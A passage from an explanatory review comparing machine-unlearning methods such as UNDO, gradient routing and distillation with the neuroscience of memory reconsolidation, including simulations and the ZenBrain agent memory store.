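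damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random numbers

A larger α removes more of the old weights, and β sets the amount of noise. Setting both to 1 gives a completely random network. In the two-path example, where the weights are 0.9 and −0.3, setting α to 0.6 and β to 0 shrinks them to 0.36 and −0.12. They still cancel in the training context, but the response without the context falls from 0.9 to 0.36, so the old computation is weaker even though both weights shrank by the same proportion.

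In the experiments, too, models with a higher α were harder to retrain but needed more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing. The advantage was less clear when UNDO was used to remove dangerous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. Relearning was slower, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a broad test of knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they gave the model too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

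*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also moves the weights back towards a random starting point, but in many small steps. Each step mixes the current weights with newly drawn random ones. If every step kept 90% of the existing weights, about 12% of the original values would remain after 20 steps.

These methods treat the old computation in different ways:

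| Method | What happens to the old computation | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on activations | Training tries to edit it while the behaviour is active | Examples of the unwanted behaviour |
| Kwon and colleagues' formula | The researcher subtracts an estimate of it from the weights | Activity on target and other examples |
| Gradient routing and SGTM | It develops in a reserved region, which the researcher deletes | A decision before training, and some labels |
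| Distillation into a fresh network | It stays behind in the old network | A well-suppressed teacher and a new training run |
| UNDO | It weakens along with everything else | Distillation to repair the damage |

The best evidence of removal comes from gradient masking and distillation, neither of which relies on training to correct the old computation. Training with attacks on activations is the closest method to retrieval-extinction, since it makes the old behaviour active and then trains against it, but much of what it removed was easy to relearn. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different models, tasks and relearning tests.

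### Reconsolidation in machine learning

None of the training methods above came from reconsolidation research, though Kwon and colleagues borrowed their engram criteria from neuroscience more generally. A few other projects explicitly use the idea of reconsolidation.

*Neural-network models of memory consolidation and reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019), a draft that had not been peer reviewed, describes a network whose connections have a stable state. Each connection has a capacity, a number of stable AMPA receptors, a number of unstable ones, and a switch that records whether it has been strengthened for the long term. When the network retrieves a memory, the program replaces most of the stable receptors with unstable ones and turns the switch off. Signals from a simulated hippocampus then restore the stable state.

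When the researchers disconnected the hippocampus soon after retrieval, the memory was badly impaired, but it survived if they waited longer. Experiments on rats show the same pattern. Helfer and Shultz point out that earlier networks could not reproduce it because each connection had only one variable, its strength. Most modern networks have the same limitation.

The simulation shows that receptor exchange could produce a reconsolidation window, but the researchers wrote the unlocking step into the program. Every retrieval unlocks the memory, so the model does not explain boundary conditions. Its learning rule can only strengthen connections, so the model can show an unlocked memory fading but not extinction training rewriting one.

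A closer test for machine learning would give each weight in an ordinary network its own temporary learning rate. Researchers could raise the rate for weights that are active on the unwanted examples, keep it low for the rest, and train against the behaviour. They could then compare how the network relearns the behaviour with how a twin that never had it learns it. If many of the active weights also served other purposes, this method would damage the network or fail to prevent a suppressor from forming.

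The link to reconsolidation in Xu and Strohmer's work on unlearning is only an analogy. Their method balances two aims:

(1 − λ) × loss of useful performance + λ × information revealed about the forgotten data

A higher λ puts more weight on forgetting. Xu and Strohmer compare this to blurring some memories and reinforcing others, and give retrieval-extinction as an example of blurring. Their other examples include deliberate suppression, which may leave the memory intact. The objective doesn't include a reminder or a time window, and it would be the same even if retrieval-extinction did not work.

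*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) applies reconsolidation to a memory store for AI agents. The store is a database outside the language model, so changing an entry does not alter the model's weights. When the system retrieves a fact and compares it with new information, it calculates a prediction error and selects one of four responses.

| Prediction error | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Confirm the stored fact |
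| 0.1 to 0.3 | Edit part of it |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Combine it with the new information |
| Above 0.7 | Store a new, separate memory |

This resembles the usual account of boundary conditions more closely than gradient descent does. But the designer chose the thresholds, so the resemblance is not evidence that the account is true of brains. Overwriting is also much easier in a database, where each fact has its own entry.

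In the corrected October 2026 version, Bering reports that important parts of this design do not work in the production system. The program tries to record each update in columns that its database table does not have, so it stores no record. Another component is meant to require a larger error before the system overwrites a well-established fact, but it relies on records that no code writes. The experiments that remove one component at a time use simplified stand-ins in a simulation, so they do not show whether the real system benefits from reconsolidation.

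The missing records matter because updating a memory at retrieval can make it worse. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI agents, notes that people can absorb false details when they recall an event. ZenBrain was meant to keep a copy of each fact before changing it, so a user could undo a bad update, but Bering found that the undo function restores nothing.
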